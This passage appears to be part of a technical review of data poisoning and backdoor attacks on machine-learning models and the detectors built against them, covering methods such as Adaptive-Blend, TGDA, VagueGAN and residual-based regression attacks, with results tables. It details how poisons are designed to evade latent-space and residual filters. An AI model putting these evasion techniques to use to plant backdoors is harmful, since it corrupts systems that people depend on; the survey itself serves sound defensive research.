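R is an estimate of the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it still shows which way to move the points when the two distributions do not overlap. It is hard to compute in hundreds of dimensions but easy in one, where you sort both sets of values and compare them in order. Researchers often project the data onto thousands of random lines and average the results. Doan and colleagues instead used one line per class, defined by the classifier's output weights, because these directions determine the prediction.

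That choice saves computation, but the attack checks only ten directions in a latent space that has 512 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Doan and colleagues offer a proof that their distance is zero only for identical distributions, but the proof assumes that different representations always have different projections. This can't be true in general when 512 dimensions are reduced to ten. A difference at right angles to all ten directions would not increase the distance, so the attacker would not be penalized for it.

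The attack nevertheless did well against detectors that use the whole layer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept its 94% accuracy on clean images, and the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time. Clustering separated poisoned images from clean ones far less well than it had for Tan and Shokri's attack, with a separation score of 0.10 compared with 0.64 for VGG on GTSRB. Histograms of the spectral scores showed no clear gap between poisoned and clean images.

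Doan and colleagues found that their attack still left some difference between the representations of clean and poisoned images. For CIFAR-10 images of the same predicted class, the distance between the two groups was 0.084, compared with 0.253 for WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly and has no latent penalty. The distance between two random halves of the clean data was 0.027. A defender with enough known poisons might therefore still learn to tell clean and poisoned images apart.

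The attack also passed defences it was not optimized to evade, including Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that would make the model assign every image to the same class. But WaNet also passed Neural Cleanse, so the latent penalty probably doesn't explain that result.

This attacker again controls the training. The classifier's loss gives clean and triggered images equal weight, as if half the training data were poisoned. The generator and classifier first take turns training, then the attacker freezes the generator and trains only the classifier, with no latent penalty in its loss. Doan and colleagues report no test of whether a new network trained on a few of these poisoned images would also represent them like clean data.

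### What poisoned data can do alone

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, studied the case that Chen and colleagues had thought difficult. The attacker alters a few training images and their labels, and the victim trains a new network on the resulting data. These changes are designed so that ordinary training produces less separation between the network's internal representations of poisoned and clean images. The attack uses no discriminator or optimization.

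The first part of the design is to add the trigger to some images without changing their labels. One ship image with the trigger may keep the label "ship", while another is given the attacker's target class. The network then has to combine the trigger with other features, because relying on the trigger alone would misclassify the correctly labeled images. Qi and colleagues call these correctly labeled images *regularization samples*, since adding them to the training data serves the same purpose as adding Tan and Shokri's penalty to the loss.

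These images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint, partial triggers in the training data and a stronger trigger to activate the backdoor. In Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is a picture blended over the whole image. The attacker cuts it into 16 pieces and applies a random half of them to each training image at 15% opacity, then activates the backdoor with the whole picture at 20%. Varying the pieces also keeps the poisoned images from forming one tight cluster. Adaptive-Patch puts one of four faint patches on each training image and activates the backdoor with two solid patches at once.

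Qi and colleagues tested Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch on CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabeled poisons, or 0.3% of the training set. Adaptive-Blend also added 150 correctly labeled images, and Adaptive-Patch added 300. The strongest detector they tried was SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures that uses more robust statistics. It removed at least 96% of the poisons from each of six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend and none from Adaptive-Patch. After filtering and retraining, the Adaptive-Blend backdoor still succeeded 69% of the time and the Adaptive-Patch backdoor 95%. Activation clustering removed no poisons from either attack, but this is weaker evidence that they evade detection, because it also missed every poison in two of the ordinary attacks.

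The number of correctly labeled images works much like a stealth weight. For Adaptive-Blend with 150 mislabeled poisons, SPECTRE gave these results:

| Correctly labeled images with trigger | Backdoor success, no filter | Poisons removed | Backdoor success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
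| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Increasing the number of correctly labeled images from 0 to 200 lowers the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points without a filter and raises it by almost 70 with one. Adding more than 200 reduces success without making the attack any stealthier. Each figure averages three runs, and success is sometimes higher with a filter than without one even when the filter removed nothing, so differences of several points are probably noise.

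The attack works only within a fairly narrow range of poison counts. With 50 mislabeled poisons, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18% of the time, and with 1,000 the detectors began to find them. Detection also depends on which network the victim trains. Spectral signatures removed 13% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons when the victim trained ResNet-20, but 59% with VGG-16. An attacker who doesn't control training can't know in advance which result to expect.

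Detectors that do not rely on latent separation gave mixed results. STRIP overlays other images on an input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes. When it filtered training data at a setting that discarded about 10% of clean images, it removed 17% of the poisons in the ordinary blending attack and 0.7% in Adaptive-Blend. Adaptive-Blend therefore also evaded a detector it was not optimized against, and Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because the link between its trigger and the label is weaker. But when STRIP screened inputs to the finished model, it caught 99.9% of those with Adaptive-Patch's solid patches. With a fainter pair of patches, it caught 35%, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 60%. With a single patch, it caught 5%, but the backdoor worked only a quarter of the time. Neural Cleanse cut Adaptive-Patch's success rate from 97.5% to 2.2% but hardly affected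 Adaptive-Blend's.

Qi and colleagues also found that when they knew which examples were poisons, a straight boundary in the latent space could still partly separate them from clean examples. They left open whether poisoned data alone can fully remove the difference. Their attack violates an assumption about poisons rather than targeting a single detector, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detector must make some such assumption.

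### Newer detectors against the 2022 attacks

Later detectors have had more success by looking beyond one hidden layer. TED, an earlier method, follows an input through the network and records at each layer how close it is to other inputs of its predicted class. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks evaded TED. Their revised version gives more weight to the layers where triggered and clean inputs differ most. Against both attacks, more than 90% of the inputs it flagged were malicious, and its F1 score, which also accounts for malicious inputs it missed, was above 85%. Mo and colleagues designed the revision with these attacks in mind, so the results show how the attacks fare against a detector adapted to them.

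Other defences work on the finished model rather than the training data. *REFINE* (2025) uses a method called model reprogramming. In three tests against the Adaptive-Patch attack, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 54–88% to 2.5% or less, while two other defences left it at 15–46%.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested 12 attacks designed for stealth in the images or the latent representations against 17 defences. Defences that examine the network's parameters could mitigate these attacks, because the attacks left a few neurons strongly tied to the backdoor. The paper also introduced Grond, an attack that limits changes to the parameters while inserting the backdoor. Grond requires access to the model during training, which an attacker who only supplies data does not have.

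## Later generators and the detectors tested against them, 2020 to 2025

pGAN's generator tries to raise the same training loss that its classifier tries to lower, which makes that part of the attack a *zero-sum game*. Lu and colleagues objected that the two sides in a real poisoning attack have different goals, because the attacker cares about the victim's loss on clean test data, not on the training set.

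They described poisoning instead as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the attacker (the leader) moves first, the victim (the follower) responds, and each has its own loss. Mathematically, this is a bilevel problem. To measure the effect of the zero-sum simplification, they ran their own attack with separate losses and with a shared loss on ten-class MNIST, adding poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. With separate losses, accuracy fell by 2.79 percentage points for a linear classifier, 1.50 for a three-layer network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. With a shared loss, the linear classifier lost 0.02 points and the two neural networks became slightly more accurate.

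The objection is less damaging to pGAN than these figures suggest. In the same paper, pGAN lowered the three models' accuracy by 2.52, 1.09 and 0.74 points, between two thirds and nine tenths of the drop from the new attack. One possible reason is that pGAN can output an image that looks like a 3 and label it "5", while Lu and colleagues' attack alters real images and keeps their true labels. A high training loss may better predict damage when the label can be wrong.

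### A generator that accounts for retraining

The new attack, *total gradient descent ascent* (TGDA), uses an autoencoder as its generator. The autoencoder takes a real image and its label and outputs an altered image. The attacker knows the victim's training data, model and training procedure, but not the test data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder to reproduce ordinary images, and train a copy of the victim's model on clean data.
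2. Let the autoencoder alter a batch of images. Estimate how these would change the victim's parameters, and how that change would affect the loss on validation data. Update the autoencoder to raise that loss.
3. Train the copy of the victim's model for 20 steps on clean images and poisons together, then return to step 2.

The estimate in step 2 uses the inverse-Hessian formula from the earliest attacks, with one more link from the poisons to the autoencoder's parameters. Lu and colleagues compute it with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors. Because the attacker optimizes the autoencoder rather than the individual poisons, adding poisons does not slow the attack. The attack took 1.1, 15 and 75 hours against the three MNIST models, 16 to 29 times faster than the back-gradient method.

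That was fast enough to attack CIFAR-10, although the largest model required splitting the data across eight processors. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 69.4% to 65.2% and cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deeper image network, from 95.0% to 89.4%. MetaPoison, a targeted attack that Lu and colleagues adapted for comparison, lowered the same models' accuracy by 1.1 and 2.1 points. Adding more poisons reduced accuracy only slowly, and even with as many poisons as clean images, the share of accuracy lost was far smaller than the share of data poisoned.

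TGDA's objective has no evasion term. Its poisons are stealthy because of step 1, which trains the autoencoder to reproduce digits, so the first poisons it makes look like digits. The final poisons made for the two neural networks still looked close to real digits, but those made for the linear classifier were easy to tell apart from them. Without step 1, the poisons looked unlike the training data and also did less damage (0.26, 0.57 and 0.41 points on the three MNIST models), probably because the optimizer had a worse starting point.

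The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, with and without a filter that removes 3% of the training data. The loss filter removes the examples with the highest loss, and the influence filter removes those with the largest estimated effect on the model. Sever computes each example's gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the examples furthest along it. Spectral signatures works similarly, but with latent representations instead of gradients.

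| Victim's model | TGDA, no filter | TGDA, loss filter | TGDA, influence filter | TGDA, Sever | pGAN, no filter | pGAN, loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.52 | 2.49 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that Sever is potentially a good defence. It did better than the other filters, but it eliminated only about 12% of the damage to the neural networks and 24% of the damage to the linear classifier. A perfect filter that discarded the same number of points could have removed every poisoned one.

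The last two columns, an independent test of pGAN, offer little support for its evasion term. pGAN did less damage than TGDA before filtering, and the loss filter barely affected either attack on the neural networks. On the linear classifier, the filter reduced pGAN's damage noticeably less than TGDA's (0.03 points against 0.23), but TGDA remained slightly more harmful. Lu and colleagues tested the influence filter and Sever only on their own attack, TGDA, so pGAN's discriminator might still have helped against a stronger detector.

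Attackers who do not know the victim's model can use a surrogate, but the damage depends on which one they choose. Poisons made against the convolutional network lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poisons made for that classifier did, and the three-layer network's by 1.47. Poisons made against the linear classifier lowered the neural networks' accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

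### DeepPoison and guided diffusion

DeepPoison, a 2021 attack, has one generator and two discriminators. The generator is meant to make poisons that a person cannot distinguish from honest examples. According to Ramirez and colleagues' survey, one discriminator controls how strongly the generator may perturb an example, and the other imitates the victim's model so that the attacker can test the effect of the poisons. This second discriminator serves much the same purpose as pGAN's classifier.

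The survey describes DeepPoison as highly resistant to existing defences, and links this to many of those defences being built around visible patches. DeepPoison spreads its changes over an example's features, so a detector that looks for patches is a weak test of it. Its resistance to such detectors does not show that it would evade one that compares the whole distribution of poisons with clean data.

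*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), by Souri and colleagues, changes the images from which the optimization starts. It builds on *gradient matching*, a way of making poisons without retraining the victim's model. The attacker computes the gradient that would push the model towards the desired mistake, then makes small changes to correctly labeled images until training on them produces a similar gradient. The victim's ordinary training then moves the model towards that mistake. Earlier versions started from random clean images, many of which are poor starting points.

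Souri and colleagues generate better starting images with a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps:

1. At each step, nudge the developing image towards a lower gradient-matching loss, using a pretrained classifier to compute it.
2. Use the finished images as the starting points for an existing targeted or backdoor attack.
3. Discard the poisons that turn out to be ineffective, since the diffusion process is random and some starting images work badly.

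The guidance is deliberately weak, so the diffusion model keeps each image close to its training distribution. The guidance strength works like a stealth weight, because stronger guidance would favor the attack's goal over realism. The finished images also have to match their labels. Souri and colleagues found that the resulting attacks were much stronger than those starting from random clean images. They argue that the poisons are hard to detect because they look natural and carry plausible labels. This argument applies to human inspection, not to detectors that examine latent representations.

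### VagueGAN in federated learning

In federated learning the server never sees its clients' data, so a detector has to rely on the models they send. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for this setting, VagueGAN, and a defence against it. Each malicious client trains a GAN on its own data, replaces all of that data with the GAN's output, and then takes part in training as usual.

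There is no classifier in this attack, and nothing in the objective rewards damage. The generator simply learns to imitate real data badly. A *suppression factor* κ, between 0 and 1, is supposed to control how badly:

min over G, max over D, of the average of log[(1 + κ)D(x)] over real data + the average of log[1 − (1 + κ)D(G(z))] over generated data.

Sun and colleagues derive that the generator settles where the density of generated data equals (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) times the density of real data, a ratio of two thirds at κ = 0.2. But one density cannot be two thirds of the other everywhere, because both must add up to 1 over all possible examples. Substituting D′ = (1 + κ)D turns the objective into that of an ordinary GAN. The best discriminator's outputs are therefore smaller, but the best generator still matches the distribution of the real data exactly.

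In practice, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the damage and made the poisoned models easier to distinguish from honest ones. The effect must come from training that stops short of the ideal solution. One possible cause is how the program handles values of D above 1/(1 + κ), or 0.83 at κ = 0.2, where the second logarithm is undefined. Sun and colleagues also stop training the GAN early, after about half the rounds it would need to converge. Stopping earlier gives noisier images, which do more damage but are easier to detect.

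Their main experiments had 60 clients, and the server chose ten at random each round. The table gives the global model's accuracy when 30% of clients were malicious and the data were evenly distributed among clients. The label-flipping attack relabels one class as another in the ten-class datasets, and the noise attack adds strong random noise to every image.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Heavy noise | VagueGAN |
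|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 46.7% | 48.6% | 39.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.3% | 42.0% | 36.2% | 29.4% |

VagueGAN did the most damage on every dataset, but its advantage was small except on the two datasets with 100 classes. Flipping a single class is also a modest attack on a ten-class model.

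Six existing detectors failed to identify the malicious clients. One of these detectors uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each model to its position along the few directions in which the models vary most, then looks for outliers. In a smaller experiment on Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious, it found an average of 5.3 malicious clients when they flipped labels but only 0.9 when they used VagueGAN.

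These six failures are not fully independent, because five of the six detectors, as Sun and colleagues implemented them, begin with PCA. Sun and colleagues also measured stealth as closeness between honest and poisoned models after PCA, and used that measure to choose κ and the length of training. The attack therefore had an advantage against most of the detectors, even though it did not optimize directly against their scores.

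Their own defence also uses PCA, but follows each client over 80 rounds. An honest client's model changes from round to round, while a client using VagueGAN keeps training on similar artificial images, so its models stay unusually close together. In one run, the average distance of a client's models from their centre ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 for the four malicious clients and from 3.3 to 8.3 for the honest ones. With six malicious clients, the defence found 5.8 of them on average, and the global model's accuracy returned to 87.9%. Removing those clients also removed their real data, so the near-complete recovery shows that the poisons caused the damage and that losing the real data hardly mattered.

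The defence needs at least one client that the server knows to be honest, for comparison. Sun and colleagues also warn that an attacker could evade it by varying the generator over time.

An unrelated attack, also called *VagueGAN* (Faisal and Jhuma, 2025), targets systems that generate images. A network called PoisonerNet adds faint changes to the input of a GAN, whose output then guides a diffusion model. PoisonerNet's objective penalizes visible differences, abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and unusual frequencies, and rewards mistakes by the GAN's discriminator. Spectral signatures found only about a tenth of the poisons (recall 0.105), but the measured backdoor effect was also small. An attack that changes little should be hard to detect, so this result is weak evidence of how much damage an attacker can do at a given level of stealth. The experiments also started from a single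 image.

### Using a GAN as the detector

A defender can train a GAN too, and keep its discriminator as a filter. This is the idea behind De-Pois, for which Chen and colleagues assume a trusted set equal to 20% of the training data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a GAN on the trusted set and use it to produce more examples of each class, until the enlarged set is as big as the training set. A separate classifier checks that the new examples match their labels.
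2. Train a second GAN on the enlarged set. Its discriminator, the *critic*, learns to give higher scores to examples that resemble clean data with the same label.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the critic's scores on the enlarged set, and flag any training example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

The scores were roughly normally distributed, so the last step should flag about 2.5% of clean examples. The critic never trains on the suspicious data, so an attacker cannot shift it by clustering poisons.

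Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois on pGAN, a targeted clean-label attack, label flipping and an attack on regression. Its accuracy and F1 score both averaged above 0.9. It also outperformed Steinhardt and colleagues' filters against poisons from Yang and colleagues' 2017 autoencoder. None of these attacks was optimized against De-Pois's critic. Its success against pGAN suggests that poisons that fool the attack's own discriminator may not fool one trained separately on trusted data. But Chen and colleagues tested pGAN only with α set to 0.5, so we can't tell whether putting more weight on evasion would have helped the attack.

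An attacker who knows about De-Pois can target its critic as well as the classifier it protects. Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, did this on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that most increases a model's error. They applied it first to the critic and then to the classifier. The critic rejected 35% of the images altered to fool only the classifier and 21% of those altered to fool both. The original critic also rejected 21% when they attacked copies of the two models trained on the originals' outputs, so an attacker does not need access to the critic's internal values.

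The changes to the images were large, however. For their overall comparison, Anani and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.7, most of the distance from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At 0.3, the attack with full access already reduced the combined accuracy of the critic and classifier to below 40%, counting a rejected image as a success for the defence. The researchers measured whether an existing classifier misclassified the images the critic accepted, but they did not train a new model on those images. The result therefore shows that the critic is easy to fool, but not how much damage the accepted images would do as poisons.

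### Detectability against surviving repair

A defender can also work on the trained model instead of the data. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that a backdoor must then survive both detection and repair, which tries to remove the backdoor without finding it first. Using more poisoned samples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

This detector scores whole models, unlike the others in this section, so its AUC is the probability that it scores a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. The defender needs only the model and a small trusted set.

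The repair retrains the model on the trusted set with two extra terms in the loss. One keeps the parameters close to their old values, and the other pushes the latent representations of each class away from their old positions. This is meant to move clean images to new positions while triggered images, which are absent from the trusted set, stay where they were and lose their association with the target class. Lukas and Kerschbaum stop the repair before accuracy drops by more than two percentage points, and count it as successful if the backdoor then works at most 5% of the time.

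The detector uses the repaired model as a reference. It searches for a pattern that makes the original model predict a given class while the repaired model still classifies the input correctly. Neural Cleanse, which has no such reference, often finds patterns that would make any model misclassify inputs, whether or not it has a backdoor.

With a simple patch as the trigger, five poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images gave a success rate of 69% and an AUC of 0.56, barely above chance. Twenty poisons raised these to 99% and 0.80. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, 100 poisons succeeded only 3% of the time, while 4,000 succeeded 93% of the time with an AUC of 0.96. On CIFAR-10, removing a backdoor lowered accuracy by about one point when it was made with ten poisons and by nearly two when it was made with 2,000.

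The table includes the two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to avoid latent separation. For the repair, the defender had a trusted set equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet (about 30,000 images).

| Dataset and attack | Poisons | Backdoor success | AUC of detector | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple patch | 50 | 100% | 0.76 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 50 | 94% | 0.65 | 0% |
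| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 50 | 100% | 0.73 | 0% |
| ImageNet, simple patch | 4,000 | 97% | 0.97 | 4% |
| ImageNet, Adaptive-Blend | 4,000 | 56% | 0.95 | 5% |
| ImageNet, Adaptive-Patch | 4,000 | 75% | 1.00 | 3% |

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch had evaded filters that examine the training data, but on CIFAR-10 a defender with 500 trusted images could remove both backdoors without first detecting them. On ImageNet, a trusted set of 1% was too small, and the two backdoors still worked 44% and 48% of the time after repair. These repair figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

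Lukas and Kerschbaum then designed two attacks against their own defence. In the first, the attacker only supplies data, splitting the trigger into pieces, putting one piece on each poisoned sample, and using several at once to activate the backdoor. The backdoor still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but was easy to detect. In the second, the attacker controls training and stores the backdoor in a small, random subset of the parameters. This backdoor kept a success rate of at least 75%, with a detection AUC of at most 0.66.

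The researchers found no data poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair. This was also true of CLIP, a large model trained on images and text. Its backdoors were easier to detect than those in smaller models, but they mostly survived repair with a 1% trusted set. Training CLIP from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers added the backdoors by fine-tuning an already trained model. Backdoors learned during the original training might behave differently.

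### Can effective poisoning always be detected?

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, claim to prove mathematically that any attack that poisons a dataset effectively can also be detected effectively. They study backdoors in labeled data. Most attack papers define poisoning as an optimization problem, but this definition would exclude an attacker who stamps a trigger on some random images. Esfandiari and colleagues therefore define poisoning probabilistically. They treat a whole dataset as a single random draw, and poisoning as a change to that dataset that produces the attacker's intended effect in a model trained on it.

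If clean data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same examples is equally likely, then a clean dataset and an effectively poisoned one cannot be independent draws from the same distribution, and a statistical test can detect the difference. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the usual one that examples are independent. The proof places no limit on the attacker's computing power. The test runs in polynomial time, whereas an earlier method with a guarantee could take exponential time and relied on an assumption about which features poisons produce.

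Some test must be able to distinguish datasets poisoned with an effective backdoor from clean ones. Suppose a trigger works in 90% of models trained on poisoned datasets and in 1% of models trained on clean ones. A defender who knew the trigger could train a model on a dataset and try the trigger on it. This test would have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. By the total variation bound, now applied to whole datasets, the distributions of poisoned and clean datasets must differ by at least 0.89. The practical difficulty is finding the difference without knowing the trigger.

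The theorem is consistent with the successful attacks described so far, partly because it guarantees in general only that the test does better than guessing, so an AUC of 0.51 would be enough. It also applies to the dataset as a whole, while most of the filters that attackers evaded had to identify individual poisons.

In experiments, the test did much better than guessing. On the GTSRB traffic signs, Esfandiari and colleagues report a false negative rate 1.2% higher than the best existing method's and a false positive rate 0.4% lower. On CIFAR, both rates were slightly lower than the existing method's. These comparisons cover particular attacks, and the theorem does not guarantee similar error rates against an attacker who optimizes poisons to evade the test.

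The defender also needs a data source that was clean at some earlier time, because the test detects changes in the source. A company updating a dataset it has already checked may have one, but someone collecting a new dataset from the web usually does not.

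## Damage and detection risk in regression, 2026

Most of the attacks so far target classifiers, where each poison carries one of a few labels. A regression model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, and an attacker can set a poison's label to any number in the permitted range. The difference between that label and the model's prediction is called the *residual*, and a large one is an obvious sign of trouble. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built their detection penalty from residuals, and found that the resulting poisons often made a defended model worse than an undefended one. Their attack and defence first appeared in Carnerero Cano's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*.

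### A penalty that draws poisons to one standard deviation

The attacker chooses the poisons to maximize

αL − (1 − α)R,

where L is the victim's mean squared error on clean validation data after training on the poisons, and R is the detection risk. The stealth weight is 1 − α.

To compute R, the attacker trains a model on clean data and measures σ, the standard deviation of its residuals. The attacker then makes two copies of this model, one shifted up by σ and one down by σ, and multiplies the poisons' loss under one copy by their loss under the other.

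Take a single poison with residual r from the clean model, and let the loss be half the squared residual, with no regularization. The two copies give losses of (r − σ)²/2 and (r + σ)²/2, so

R = (r² − σ²)²/4.

The penalty is zero at r = σ and r = −σ, σ⁴/4 on the regression line, 2.25σ⁴ at 2σ, and 16σ⁴ at 3σ. It therefore pushes poisons toward one standard deviation from the line. If clean residuals follow a normal distribution, about 32% of clean examples lie further from the line than that, so a filter that removes the examples with the largest residuals will remove many clean ones before it reaches the poisons.

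The paper describes R as penalizing points near these two bounds, but the formula penalizes them least. The rest of the paper is consistent with the formula, since the product is meant to find poisons that lie neither on the line nor in the corners of the permitted range.

A simpler penalty, the poisons' loss under the clean model, would not achieve this. Suppose the attacker moves only one poison's label. The trained parameters shift roughly in proportion to r, so the damage grows roughly as ar² for some constant a. The simpler penalty also grows as r², and one of the two terms wins at every distance. The best poison then sits either on the line or at the edge of the permitted range, and jumps from one to the other at some value of α. With the product, the penalty eventually grows as r⁴, and the best position is

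r² = σ² + 2αa/(1 − α).

As α rises from 0 towards 1, the poison moves smoothly outwards from σ until it reaches the edge of the range.

For several poisons, the formula multiplies two average losses, which favors poisons on the same side of the line. If all of them lie at +σ, R is zero. If half lie at +σ and half at −σ, R is σ⁴, four times its value for poisons on the line. Poisons on opposite sides would also partly cancel each other's effect, so both terms of the objective favor keeping them on the same side.

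R depends on a poison's features only through the model's prediction, whereas pGAN's discriminator evaluates the whole example. An attacker could give a poison an unlikely combination of features, each within its permitted range, and R would add no penalty as long as the label stayed close to the prediction. Such a poison could also tilt the regression line more than one with typical features. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues considered a penalty based on distance from the clean data, but chose residuals because the leading defences for regression are based on detecting large losses or gradients.

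### Putting the two terms on the same scale

In a synthetic example where L and R kept their original scales, the poisons were outliers at α = 1 but already close to the clean data at α = 0.6. Lowering α to 0.4 or 0.2 made little difference. The detection term dominated at all three lower settings, so the attacker could not use α to choose a compromise between damage and detection risk.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide R by the highest risk in any batch of poisons made at α = 1, when the attacker ignores detection. They divide L by the validation error of the model trained with the previous batches of poisons, or with clean data for the first batch. With these changes, the poisons moved gradually inwards as α fell.

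The normalized penalty acts mainly on extreme outliers. If the poisons made at α = 1 lie 10σ from the line, the reference risk is about 2,450σ⁴. A poison at 3σ then has a normalized risk of only 0.007, compared with 0.0001 for one on the line. The damage term can therefore push poisons much farther than σ from the line unless α is small.

The reference for L also changes with every batch. As earlier poisons raise the validation error, the same absolute increase counts for less, so a fixed α does not keep the trade-off between absolute damage and detection risk constant.

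### Gradients from a short training run

Earlier attacks on regression used the inverse-Hessian formula, which needs a fully trained model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead use *reverse-mode differentiation*, as the back-gradient attack of 2017 did. This method works backwards through a fixed number of training steps and gives a gradient for each poisoning point's label as well as its features.

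The attack proceeds in batches:

1. Copy randomly chosen training examples to use as the starting poisons, and put them in place of other clean examples.
2. Train the model for T steps, compute the gradient of the normalized objective, and move the poisons in that direction.
3. Clip any feature or label that leaves its permitted range, and repeat from step 2.
4. Fix the finished batch in the training set and start the next one.

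For a linear model on the loan data, the attacker updated each batch 120 times and trained its copy of the model for T = 30 steps per update, or 3,600 training steps per batch plus the backward passes. The victim's model trained for the same number of steps as the attacker's copy, with the same step size. The linear models also started from zero and used the full dataset at every step. The attacker could therefore reproduce the victim's unfiltered training exactly, and stopping early did not reduce accuracy. An attacker who had to guess the length of training would have less precise gradients.

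Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used four datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Poisons per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan (interest rates) | 3,361 | 88 | 252 |
| Heart Disease | 1,599 | 28 | 120 |
| Boston Housing | 253 | 13 | 19 |
| Appliances (energy use) | 9,868 | 16 | 740 |

Each batch is 7.5% of the training set, and six batches bring the poison to 45% of the total. The attacks targeted linear models on all four datasets and small neural networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units, on Loan and Heart Disease. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data.

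### TRIM, Huber and SEVER

The attacker knows the victim's data and model but not the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the poisons against three existing defences. The attack used no score or threshold from any of them.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced the TRIM defense. TRIM fits a model to all the data, keeps a fixed number of examples with the smallest residuals, and refits the model to those. It then selects again from the full dataset and repeats the process until the loss stops changing. The defender must choose in advance how many examples to keep.

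Jagielski and colleagues developed TRIM against attacks that placed poisons as far as possible from the regression line. Those attacks multiplied the error of unprotected models by as much as 155.7, while with TRIM the median increase was 6.1%. These figures correct an earlier version, in which a bug made TRIM look better. Jagielski and colleagues also proved an error bound that holds if TRIM finds the best possible choice of examples, though it may settle on a worse one. For a model without regularization, if the number of poisons is a fraction a of the number of clean examples, at least a fraction 1 − a of the clean examples have an average error no more than 1/(1 − a) times that of a model trained only on clean data. If poisons make up 20% of the total, a is 0.25, and the bound covers three quarters of the clean examples with a factor of 1.33. At 45% of the total, it covers only 18% of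 them, with a factor of 5.5.

Huber regression keeps every training example. It penalizes small residuals by their square, as ordinary regression does, but beyond a threshold the penalty grows linearly, so a distant example pulls on the fit no harder than one at the threshold. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried thresholds from 1.1 to 10. If these are in units of the residuals' standard deviation, as in common software, a poisoning example with a residual of one standard deviation keeps its full pull at every threshold they tried.

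*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced SEVER, the gradient filter that did best against Lu and colleagues' attack. The filter looks for large gradients that point the same way, since poisons need such gradients to move the model much. In linear regression, the gradient of the loss on an example is its residual times its features. The paper tested the filter on a drug-design dataset with 10% corrupted examples. The test error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 on clean data.

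All three defences react to large residuals, either directly or through the gradient. They count as held-out detectors because the attack never used them, but R targets the assumption they share. Their failure is therefore good evidence that an attacker need not know which residual-based defence the victim uses. It is weaker evidence that the attack would evade a different kind of detector, such as Paudice and colleagues' distance filter, which could flag unusual features.

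### When a defence leaves the model worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure success by *defence gain*:

(error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence.

Error here means the mean squared error on test data divided by the average squared test label. A gain of 50% means the defence halves the poisoned model's error, and a gain of −100% means the defence doubles it.

Without a defence, test error rose with α on every dataset, as the trade-off predicts. The neural networks had higher errors than the linear models under attack. With defences, the results for linear models were as follows:

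- At α = 1, where the attacker ignored detection, some defences still increased the error. Those that helped did so only at low poison fractions, for example below 15%, and did harm above that.
- At α = 0.3, the attack did less damage than at α = 1 but still got past the defences and caused substantial errors.
- At α = 0.1, where stealth dominated, most defences had a negative gain.

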